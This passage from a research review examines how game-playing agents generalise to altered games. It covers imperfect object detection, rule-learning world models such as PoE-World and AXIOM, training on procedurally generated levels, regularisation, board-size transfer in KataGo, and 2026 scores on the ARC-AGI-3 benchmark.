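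Two studies tested SCoBots with imperfect object detection. In the first, Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poor detector by giving it a 5% chance of missing an object and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels in each direction. On every game except Kangaroo, neural agents trained with this noise scored about as well as agents given perfect information. Because they could adapt to the errors during training, the result doesn't show how an agent trained with perfect detection would perform with a worse detector.

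Grandien and colleagues used their SPACE-based detector to replace the simulated errors with real ones. The table shows average scores for agents with the same neural network and the full set of relations, and for a pixel agent.

| Game | Perfect objects | Learned detector | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | 93.0 | 65.0 | 90.3 |

The agent lost almost nothing in Pong, but in Boxing it did much worse than the agent that saw only pixels. This is surprising because the detector was slightly more accurate overall in Boxing and often missed the ball in Pong. Perhaps landing a punch requires more exact positions than returning a ball. In any case, a detector's average accuracy isn't a good guide to how well an agent will play with it. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, and the researchers didn't train an agent there, partly because the game's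 delayed rewards make it hard to learn.

Converting the neural networks into readable rules lowered scores further. The best rule-based agents with the learned detector averaged 14.4 in Pong and 51.8 in Boxing. Each average covers only five games, so small differences mean little, but the drop in Boxing is large.

Both studies measured the effect of detection errors only on the original games. Changing a game could impair the detector as well as the policy, since a network trained to find objects in ordinary Breakout may not detect a red paddle.

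## Can later systems that learn a game's rules carry them to altered games?

An agent that can detect every object must still predict what the objects will do. The Schema Network learned local rules for this and planned with them, and several later systems do the same with richer kinds of rules. The most thoroughly tested is PoE-World, whose rules transferred to new arrangements of familiar objects in two Atari games after a little practice on those arrangements. We know much less about how well such systems work when the rules change, because their developers have mostly tested them on games with fixed rules.

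### Inferring a description of the game

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent. EMPA represents its model of a game in the Video Game Description Language, a small language for defining simple two-dimensional games. A description covers the types of object and what happens when two types collide, such as "a key disappears when the player touches it". Like a schema, this rule still applies when the key is in a new position.

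EMPA chooses between descriptions by Bayesian inference:

P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules)

The last term is how plausible the rules were before play began. It encodes expectations about objects, physics, agents and goals, modelled on knowledge that people have from infancy. In a made-up example, EMPA starts with a 90% probability that green blocks are walls and a 10% probability that the player can push them. The player then bumps into one and it moves. If a wall had a 1% chance of moving and a pushable block had a 95% chance, the probability that the blocks can be pushed rises to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.009), or 91%.

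The agent explores by trying actions that should reveal unknown causes, and it plans by simulating the game with the rules it has inferred. Tsividis and colleagues compared it with 300 people on 90 games simpler than Atari games and describe its learning as human-level. The comparison mainly concerns how fast a player learns a new game, which is a different skill from coping with a change to a familiar one.

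EMPA can learn only rules that its language can express. *Synthesizing World Models for Bilevel Planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls the languages of such systems restrictive. The 2025 PoE-World paper adds that these systems did well on benchmarks that their developers designed together with the languages.

### Many small programs in place of one

One way around this restriction is to write the rules in an ordinary programming language. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, a language model writes a game's rules as one Python program. It then repairs the program when its predictions are wrong. The method worked in simple grid worlds but not in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer climbs ladders and jumps over a skull to fetch a key, WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly let the player fly around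 the map.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into hundreds of small programs, each of which predicts a single property of one type of object. For example, one program predicts a horizontal speed of −1 when the player is standing on a conveyor belt and no button is pressed. Another predicts the vertical speeds of a jump over several frames. For Montezuma's Revenge, the programs add up to more than 4,000 lines.

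#### How the system finds and combines its rules

A person first records a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which needn't show good play. The one for Montezuma's Revenge never earned a point. The system then learns in three steps:

1. It describes short stretches of the demonstration to the language model GPT-4o, including what each object touched and how it changed. The model suggests causes in words, for instance four possible reasons for one change, and then turns each into a program.
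2. It gives every program a weight, choosing the weights that make the recorded frames most probable.
3. It deletes programs with weights below 0.01, and repeats all three steps when the agent has gathered new frames.

The Schema Network's learner rejects any rule that predicts something that doesn't happen. PoE-World accepts many wrong rules at first and relies on the weights to remove them, so it can also handle events that happen only some of the time.

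To combine the programs, PoE-World treats each prediction as a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value. It multiplies the distributions after raising each to the power of its weight, θ:

P(value) ∝ p₁(value)^θ₁ × p₂(value)^θ₂ × …

Suppose a player next to a wall presses left. One program, with a weight of 1, predicts that pressing left gives a speed of −2. Another, with a weight of 2, predicts that touching a wall gives a speed of 0.

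| Speed | "Left" program | "Wall" program | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The combined model correctly predicts that the player will probably stop. Away from the wall, the second program gives all speeds the same probability and so has no effect. The Schema Network's published formulas have no simple way to express "move left unless something is in the way". PoE-World's programs can also use the whole history of play, so they can take into account things no single frame shows, such as how long the player has been falling.

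The combined predictions are still rough, so the system also learns constraints on which scenes are physically possible. For example, a player on a rope must be lined up with the rope's centre.

#### How it plans

Reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge takes at least 100 actions, and with eight actions available at each step, there are 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 actions. PoE-World therefore plans first on a coarser map. Each point on the map is a contact between objects, such as the player touching a ladder, and two points are linked if the player can get from one to the other in simulation. After finding the shortest route to the goal, the planner searches for the actions needed for each stage. If a stage proves impossible in the real game, the system updates its rules, removes the link and looks for another route.

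Piriyakulkij and colleagues supply the goal, such as touching the key, and a function that determines whether two objects touch. The objects come from OCAtari. The team tested only two games because they had to repair OCAtari's output separately for each one.

#### Altered Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

For the altered Pong, the team layered three games, giving one player three balls and three opponents. For the altered Montezuma's Revenge, they stacked three copies of the lower part of the first room and flipped two of them, so the player must pass more skulls and climb more ladders. Both are layout changes as defined here, because the objects are of familiar types and behave as before.

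| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's rules, PoE-World's planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's scores fell only a little when the games changed. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, it kept about 85% of its margin above that minimum. But its score had little room to fall, because it already lost ordinary Pong by 12 points. PPO won that game by 17 after long training.

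Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe the generalisation as zero-shot, although the agents could train on each game for up to 3,000 steps before the test, or about two and a half minutes of play at three frames a step. PPO had a different advantage, since it had trained on the original games for 20 million steps before starting the altered ones. It still lost altered Pong by 18.7 points after 100,000 further steps, having won the original by 17. The altered game is probably harder, since PPO won it by only 1.3 points even after 20 million steps on it.

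Despite the scores of 100 for Montezuma's Revenge, many individual attempts failed. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts in the ordinary game and four of nine in the altered one. The team counted repeated attempts with the same initial rules as part of training. Without the constraints on possible scenes, the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts in each version, though nine attempts are too few to measure the difference well.

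Prediction accuracy is more direct evidence that the rules carried over. During random play, PoE-World correctly predicted 76% of the properties of moving objects in ordinary Montezuma's Revenge and 83% in the altered version. WorldCoder predicted 58% and 65% correctly. PoE-World predicted every moving object correctly in only 31% of frames in the ordinary game and 43% in the altered one.

### Where the predictions go wrong

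Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested PoE-World's predictions more strictly in *Mind-Studio*. They held down one button for eight frames and checked whether the model predicted the player's position to the exact pixel. For the actions the agent chose in Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World was right 0.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for their own system, Mind-Studio. PoE-World almost never predicted leftward or rightward movements exactly, but it predicted the effect of pressing up better than Mind-Studio did.

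Mind-Studio returns to a single program, a complete simulator written by a language model. The system picks out the recorded moments when something unusual happened and gives them to the model with a "skill file", which describes the objects, the controls and fixed features such as walls. During play, another language model uses the simulated result of each possible action to choose which action to take.

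PoE-World's rules may still be useful for planning despite these figures. A prediction that puts the player one pixel out of place counts as a complete miss, but an agent that replans often can correct such an error. Greater accuracy also brought no extra progress in that comparison. The agent reached five of eight subgoals whether it used Mind-Studio, PoE-World or the real game as a perfect simulator, so the planner was probably what limited it. With another language model as planner, PoE-World was right 11% of the time and Mind-Studio was never right.

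Dong and colleagues also replaced PoE-World's own planner because it didn't finish within their time limit of at most eight hours. PoE-World's developers had said that most runs take less than 24 hours, using up to 100 processors at once for part of the planning. The study therefore tests PoE-World's predictions in a different agent, and it uses only the original games.

### Rules for a world with chance

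Chance matters more in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that learns Crafter's rules from a single episode without rewards. Each rule has a condition and an effect, which can be a set of probabilities. One rule might be that a zombie near the player will probably move closer. A language model explores the game and writes a rule for each change it observes. OneLife then adjusts each rule's weight using only the moments when that rule's condition held.

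Each model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke a rule of the game. OneLife did better than the alternatives but still chose correctly only 18.7% of the time. The same rules scored 10.8% with PoE-World's method of setting weights and 13.0% with no weights. Random guessing scored 8.5%, and WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing happens by chance, scored 0%.

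In a test of planning, OneLife had to identify the better of two plans for each of three tasks. In one task, the choice was between making a sword before fighting zombies and attacking them straight away. OneLife chose correctly all three times, but random guessing would do the same one time in eight. These tests put the player in prepared situations within ordinary Crafter, so they measure how well the system learned the game's original rules.

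### Learning the objects along with the rules

PoE-World and OneLife receive a list of objects, as the Schema Network did. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that has to find the objects too. AXIOM explains each frame as a set of coloured blobs with positions and sizes, and sorts them into types by colour and shape. It then learns two things about them. The first is a collection of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, each of which is a linear formula:

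next state = D × present state + b

The second is a set of clusters that record when each motion applies. Each cluster combines an object's type, position and speed with the player's action and the type and distance of the nearest object. It also predicts reward.

When no existing motion or cluster explains a new frame well, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames, it tries merging clusters and keeps the mergers that improve an overall measure of how well it predicts motion and reward. For example, after missing the ball in several places, it can merge these events into a rule that the player loses a point when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen. AXIOM has to learn that a rule applies across positions, which the Schema Network's designers built in. In two games where the player moves freely in all directions, scores fell from 190 to 45 and from 206 to 48 without merging.

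To plan, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of 32 actions, looking for high reward and new information about the rules. The team compared it with two neural agents, DreamerV3 and the model-free BBF, on ten simple games of 10,000 steps each. AXIOM earned the most reward on six games and tied for the most on two, but came last on the other two, contrary to the statement in the paper's text that it was at least on par everywhere. On one of those two, modelled on Freeway, a version of AXIOM that didn't seek information got the best score because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions.

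#### New colours and shapes in the middle of a game

In a further test, the team changed the colours or shapes of all the objects after 5,000 steps and let the agents continue learning. New shapes did little harm to AXIOM's performance, because it still matched the objects to their old types. New colours often lowered its score for a while. In a game about catching bombs, AXIOM classified the recoloured player and bomb as new types of object and misidentified the enemy as the player. Its score recovered after it learned how the new types moved.

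Making AXIOM ignore colour removed the drop in some games, including this one. It didn't help in games where good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour.

The neural agents coped about as well. Neither change affected BBF, and DreamerV3 had trouble only with new colours, from which it also recovered. Heins and colleagues suggest that BBF was unaffected because it had not yet learned much when the change came. If they are right, the test can't show that learning explicit rules makes an agent more robust. One caption describes the result as robustness to changes in "game mechanics", but the objects moved and scored as before.

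### Neural networks as rules

Other researchers keep the division into objects and shared rules but store the rules in neural networks. In 2020, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues proposed a network with "object files" and "schemata". Each object file stores the state of one object, and each schema is a small network that can update any object file. Two enemies of the same type have separate files but use the same schema, so what the network learns about one applies to the other. The design improved predictions of motion in scenes with several objects of the same type, but this result does not show whether it would help an agent play an altered game.

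Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add planning. Panov had also worked on the Delta Schema Network. Their agent, ObjectZero, uses Slot Attention to divide an image into objects. It then predicts each object's next state from its present state sᵢ, the action a, and the combined influence of the other objects:

next sᵢ = node(sᵢ, a, Σⱼ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, a))

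ObjectZero uses the same "node" network for every object and the same "edge" network for every pair of objects. Tree search then uses the networks' predictions to compare actions. ObjectZero did about as well as EfficientZeroV2, a similar agent that doesn't divide the image into objects, on two simulated robot tasks, touching a target with one finger and lifting a block. Vakhitov and colleagues didn't test either agent on altered games.

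Rules learned by a neural network are harder to check than rules written as programs, and they can be wrong in basic ways. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that Diamond, a neural world model that doesn't represent objects separately, sometimes predicts that a player can walk through a wall, even after training on almost 100 hours of play.

### When a rule becomes false

When a game's rules change, the agent has to notice that a prediction has failed and work out which rule was wrong. In two recent systems, a language model does this while playing an unfamiliar game. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent that stops following a plan at the first wrong prediction, so a bad rule wastes at most one action. The agent then rewrites the rule, and the new version has to reproduce everything the agent has recorded so far. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its rules in both plain language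 and code. In one example, the agent believes that an action mirrors a badge, sees a result that contradicts this, and changes the rule to say that the action rotates the badge clockwise.

| System | What reveals the error | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| EMPA | An event that its rules make unlikely | Shifts probability to other rules |
| PoE-World | New frames, or a stage of a plan that fails | Adds programs and sets all the weights again |
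| AXIOM | A frame that nothing it has learned explains | Adds a new motion or cluster |
| *Twin* | The first wrong prediction in a plan | Stops the plan and repairs the code |
| *Memento 3* | An observation that contradicts a written rule | Rewrites the rule and its code, then checks the code against past play |

Mind-Studio can also feed its errors back to the language model, but Dong and colleagues left this step out of their planning tests because the gains were inconsistent.

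Old records can hinder these repairs, as they would in a Schema Network. Suppose PoE-World has 900 frames in which a Breakout ball falls straight down, and then gathers 100 in which it drifts to the right. If one program predicts "no drift" and another predicts "drift", the best weights for all 1,000 frames give drift a probability of about 10%. The agent would need another 800 frames of the new game before the two became equally likely. A program that predicts the ball will keep its latest speed would avoid the problem, because it would be right in both versions. Discarding the old frames once the agent recognised the change would also avoid it. EMPA would have similar trouble if it assumed that a single set of rules explained everything it had seen.

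*Twin* gives the most relevant evidence, because some levels of its games introduce new mechanics. The agent's predictions became less accurate when these levels began, and it repaired its rules as it played. A program can fit both old and new records by adding a condition to a rule, for example that it applies only when a certain object is present. A program can also fit them by memorising what happened, but in one case the agent had mostly learned real rules, as removing the memorised parts of its program made it wrong about only 54 of 407 recorded events. Good predictions didn't guarantee good play, since across 25 runs the score had no correlation with how often the predictions were highly accurate.

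### What the language model already knew

PoE-World's success with a short demonstration may come partly from knowledge that a Schema Network never had. Pong and Montezuma's Revenge are famous, so GPT-4o's training data probably included text about both. A model can also guess from the names "skull" and "ladder" alone that one is deadly and the other is for climbing, before it has seen either in play.

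This knowledge isn't enough by itself. The language model that chose actions directly did no better than random play in either game, and WorldCoder, which also relies on a language model, never reached the key. WorldCoder's program let the player fire bullets, which isn't possible in Montezuma's Revenge. PoE-World is less likely to rely on such invented rules because it gives a low weight to programs that don't match the recorded frames. But these comparisons don't show how well PoE-World would do if the language model's training data had never mentioned the games.

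Dong and colleagues came closest to measuring the value of knowing the game when they removed Mind-Studio's skill file, which contains information that people supplied. In Montezuma's Revenge, the share of correct one-step predictions fell from 46% to 24% with one language model and from 35% to 14% with another, but only from 31% to 30% with a third. Removing the file did not remove anything the models had learned about the game in training, which might be why the third model hardly needed the file.

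Khan and colleagues, who developed OneLife, told its language model what survival games are generally like but withheld Crafter's specific rules. They used one general prompt for writing rules, whereas they say PoE-World uses prompts written for game mechanics that its developers had already identified. OneLife's language model may still have known or guessed some of Crafter's rules, because the game is public and words such as "zombie" and "pickaxe" hint at how those things work.

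Prior knowledge can also help when a game changes. *Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) describes a system that learns rules from game videos by searching through simple if-then programs, without a language model. For River Raid, the system correctly learned that the player's shots move up the screen, but it also learned that they vanish at three particular squares. The second rule fitted the video by coincidence and would fail elsewhere. A language model is less likely to suggest that rule because it already has some idea of how shots behave.

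The same expectations could mislead a model in a game where skulls are harmless and keys are deadly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not replace the object names with meaningless labels or reverse a familiar rule, either of which would show how much PoE-World depends on these expectations.

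## Does training on many levels, boards and rule sets remove the problem?

The Schema Network, ORBiT and PoE-World all try to improve generalisation by changing how an agent is built. A rival explanation is that the training is too narrow. An agent that only plays ordinary Breakout gains nothing from learning that a paddle can be red or sit a little higher. If it trained on thousands of versions, memorising details would no longer help it score, and it might learn what the versions have in common even with an ordinary image network. The evidence for this is strong, but mainly for the kinds of change included in the training.

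### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test this idea. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on sets of any size and test them on unseen levels. The smallest training set had 100 levels, and the largest had about two million, with a new level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for the small image network used in DQN and the larger one used in IMPALA.

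| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the choice of network made no difference, and both agents failed on a third of the new levels. With 16,000, the larger network's generalisation gap shrank from 33 percentage points to 0.3. The larger network's agent had no list of objects, world model or planner, so none of these is necessary for coping with new CoinRun levels. Architecture still matters, because the small network never solved more than 90% of new levels.

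Other games need far more levels. In a maze game where agents see only the squares around them, they solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, 87% after 16,000 and 99% after 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, adding levels even raised the score on the training levels, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. Apparently the agents learned skills on some levels that helped them on others.

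In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

The same study directly tests the usual Atari set-up. The agents played a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first and moving on only when they completed one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. PPO with the same kind of network generalises much better when trained on varied levels, so a good part of the fragility of Atari agents comes from how researchers trained them.

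Training on a few hundred levels often isn't enough. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and compared its score on new levels with the score from random play on those levels. The table shows five of the games.

| Game | Random play | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 |
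| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 |

These agents trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount for Procgen's easy setting, so the scores understate what PPO can do. But in Heist, training for 25 million steps didn't improve the agent's score on new levels. It scored 6.94 on its training levels, where random play scored 3.54.

The Miner score also depends on how the agent picks its moves. The agent scored 5.93 when it sampled each action from its policy's probabilities, but only 0.60, less than random play, when it always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness may repeat a failing move indefinitely, much as Ghosh and colleagues' DQN agent repeated its wrong guesses.

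Recent work tries to help agents generalize better from a limited set of levels. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the game's state, and reports a significant improvement on new Procgen levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents on episodes generated by a world model, concentrating on the most useful starting points. On new levels, this raised scores by up to 56% in Jumper and 38% in Maze, compared with training on generated episodes of a fixed length.

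### What varied levels leave out

Procgen's generator changes the layout, the textures and the positions of objects, but a game's physics and goal stay the same. The results therefore support training on many levels as a remedy for changes in appearance and layout. They don't show that the same agents would cope with new gravity or with a coin that lowers the score. Agents trained this way can also fail after a layout change that the generator never makes, as they did when Langosco and colleagues moved CoinRun's coin.

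A designer could also vary the physics and rewards during training, but would have to anticipate each change and write a generator for it. The agent would also need a way to tell which version it is playing. Packer and colleagues varied force, mass and friction, and their agents succeeded less often when the test values fell outside the training range.

### Regularisation and random actions

Building a generator is a lot of work, so researchers have also tried to get better generalisation from a single version. Farebrother and colleagues added two standard forms of regularisation to DQN. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which stops the network depending on just a few of them. A weight penalty discourages large weights:

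training loss = prediction error + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

They set λ to 0.0001 and dropped 5% of the units in the image-processing layers and 10% in the next layer. They trained the agents on the default mode for 50 million frames, tested them on the altered modes, and then fine-tuned them there for another 50 million. The last column of the table gives scores for agents trained on the altered mode for all 100 million frames.

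| Game and change | Zero-shot, plain | Zero-shot, regularised | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, regularised | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| HERO, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 5,026.8 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
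| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 979.7 |

Regularisation raised the zero-shot score on seven of the nine modes, though often by little. In Freeway the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, but an agent that just repeats a single action scores 5.0 there. The researchers also chose their settings using Freeway, which may partly explain why regularisation worked best in that game.

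Regularisation helped fine-tuning more. The regularised HERO agent scored about eight times as much as the plain one after the same amount of fine-tuning. On six of the nine modes, regularised agents also beat agents trained on the new mode for all 100 million frames. A network that isn't fitted too closely to the old version seems to be a better starting point for learning a new one.

In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that dropout and weight penalties both reduced the gap between training and test performance for agents trained on 500 levels, though dropout helped less. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than either, perhaps because it led the agent into situations that its usual route would have missed. Combining several methods worked only slightly better than using the best one alone, so they may all address the same problem.

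None of this gives the agent any information about the new version. Regularisation can make an agent rely less on accidental details of appearance or layout, but the agent can't learn from it that the ball now drifts or that red bricks now subtract a point.

### Changing the picture

Image augmentation changes the frames the agent sees during training but not the game itself. Cobbe and colleagues covered random parts of each frame with randomly coloured rectangles, which also raised scores on new CoinRun levels. The rectangles resemble the shapes that Gamrian and Goldberg drew in Breakout's background, so training with them might well have prevented the failure those shapes caused, though neither team tested this.

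Augmentation is safe only if it doesn't change the best action. Recolouring the whole screen is harmless in Breakout but not in a game where colour separates good objects from bad ones. Covering part of the screen in Breakout can hide the ball.

Gamrian and Goldberg instead left the trained agent alone and translated each altered frame back into ordinary Breakout. If t is a frame from the altered game and G is the translator, the agent chooses its action from

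π(a | G(t))

They had no matching pairs of ordinary and altered frames, so they trained two translators, one for each direction. They also trained two networks to distinguish translated frames from real ones, which pushed the translators to produce realistic frames. A frame translated into the other version and back also had to match the original. Without that requirement, a translator could produce a realistic Breakout frame with the ball in the wrong place.

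| Shape added to Breakout | Untouched agent | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| A brick-sized rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

The agent had scored 302 on the ordinary game, so translation restored all or nearly all of its skill without retraining it. But the translator had to train on frames from the altered game for 260,000 to 384,000 steps, and the researchers used the agent's score in that game to decide which translator to keep. The translations sometimes lost the ball, or added and removed bricks. In Road Fighter, where later levels also change the road, the agent drove only adequately with translation and then needed further training.

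Translating altered frames back into ordinary Breakout frames suits changes in appearance, because the correct action is the same in both versions. But if the paddle has been raised, redrawing it at its old height could make the agent move to where the ball would land at that height, which may be the wrong place. If the ball drifts, or hitting a red brick now loses a point, each frame already looks like ordinary Breakout, so the translator has nothing to correct.

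### Pretraining on many versions of Atari games

Atari games have far fewer built-in variants than Procgen has levels, but training on several of them still helps. In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga and colleagues (2023) trained IMPALA agents on several variants of one game, then tested and fine-tuned them on the rest. For the same total amount of training, agents that had seen more variants generalised better, and this advantage could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning on the new variant. As the number of variants grew, the agents needed larger networks than researchers normally use for Atari, which is consistent with the CoinRun results.

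Training on other games seems to help less than training on versions of the same game. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained one network on recordings of 40 Atari games in their default modes. When fine-tuned on unseen variants, the network did much better than networks trained from scratch, and better than a single-game DQN trained on 16 times as much data. But the recordings included the default versions of those games. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found only a small difference between fine-tuning an agent trained on ten Atari games and training one from scratch, and suggests that little of what an agent learns in one Atari game may apply to another.

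### Boards of different sizes

Some networks can't play an altered board game at all because they can't take in the new board. Programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of Go, chess and shogi, use a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search to look ahead. The network usually starts with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the board, and ends with a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output.

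Suppose the last layer receives 64 numbers for each point on the board and outputs one score for each possible move. On a 9-by-9 board it has 81 × 64 = 5,184 inputs and 81 outputs, so it has about 420,000 weights. On a 19-by-19 board it would need 23,104 inputs, 361 outputs and about 8.3 million weights. Training on the small board doesn't determine the extra weights. A 3-by-3 filter that takes in and outputs 64 numbers per point has 36,864 weights on either board.

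A network made entirely of convolutions can suggest moves on a board of any size. To estimate who is winning, it also has to reduce the board to a fixed number of values, which it does by global pooling. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that takes three values from each layer of features: the average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. With c layers, this gives 3c values for any board size. KataGo also feeds these values back into the rest of the network, so that one side of the board can affect its choice of move on the other.

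A flexible network still has to train on different boards. KataGo learned by playing itself, with some games on smaller boards and with randomly varied rules. These included komi, the points given to the second player as compensation, and the rules on repeating a position and on capturing one's own stones. Wu reports that a single network could handle all these variations, whereas almost all earlier reproductions of AlphaZero in Go worked only with a fixed board size and set of rules. KataGo still surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, with about a fiftieth of the computing. But KataGo trained on these variations, so its success doesn't show how it would play under a new rule.

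Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested that more directly. They trained a separate network for 20 hours on each variant of nine board games. Each network then played 300 games on each of the other variants of its board game, against the network trained on that variant.

Networks moved from a small board to a larger one often won more than half their games, and sometimes all of them. This was partly because games on small boards run faster, so these networks had completed more training in their 20 hours. Networks moved from a large board to a smaller one usually won fewer than half their games, but still won some. When the shape of the board or the condition for winning changed, the transferred networks rarely won.

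The programs in the last result already know the new rules. Their tree search runs on a correct simulation of the altered game, so it never predicts an illegal move or a wrong result. Misère Hex reverses the winning condition of ordinary Hex, so the player who connects two sides of the board loses. A network trained on ordinary Hex will still favor those connections, and the search can correct it only when it runs far enough ahead to reach the end of the game. An agent with a perfect world model can therefore still play badly if it learned which positions are promising from a different game.

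The team then trained the transferred networks for another 20 hours on the new variant. Many ended up performing about as well as networks trained only on that variant, so their first 20 hours of training had not helped. Many others did better, and a few still did much worse. Zero-shot transfer between different games mostly failed, although a network trained on Minishogi, a small form of shogi, won 97% of its games at full shogi.

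This transfer also relied on structure that people supplied. Soemers and colleagues matched inputs that had the same meaning in both games, such as "a piece belonging to player 1 is here", using the names and rule descriptions of the pieces. In the zero-shot tests, they set the weights for unmatched inputs to zero, so the network ignored them.

### Unfamiliar games

An agent that has practised under many different rules can learn how to work out new ones. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world. XLand's generator varies the layout, the goal and the rules for what happens when objects touch, and can hide some of those rules from the agent. AdA's network has a memory, and on new tasks the agent improved over its first few attempts about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. This requires much broader generalisation than new CoinRun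 levels do, although the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

General-purpose AI models have now gone further, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what the goal is. The score compares how many actions a system takes on each level with how many people took when they had never seen the game. To score 100%, a system must complete every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

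ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. In the first, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, it also kept its earlier reasoning, which was condensed when a game ran long. The table lists these results with others from 2026.

| Month | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best general-purpose model | 0.51% |
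| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, notes only | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the offline competition | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning kept | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the March and July figures in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and Faisal (2026) reports the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

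People disagree about which of Astra's September scores counts. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher one to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. But this harness lets the model remember what it has already worked out, as a human player can, without supplying any rules or plans. Memory also mattered more than extra reasoning. When the model kept only notes, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum improved its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It scored over 98% at both levels when it kept its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar benefit for GPT-5.6.

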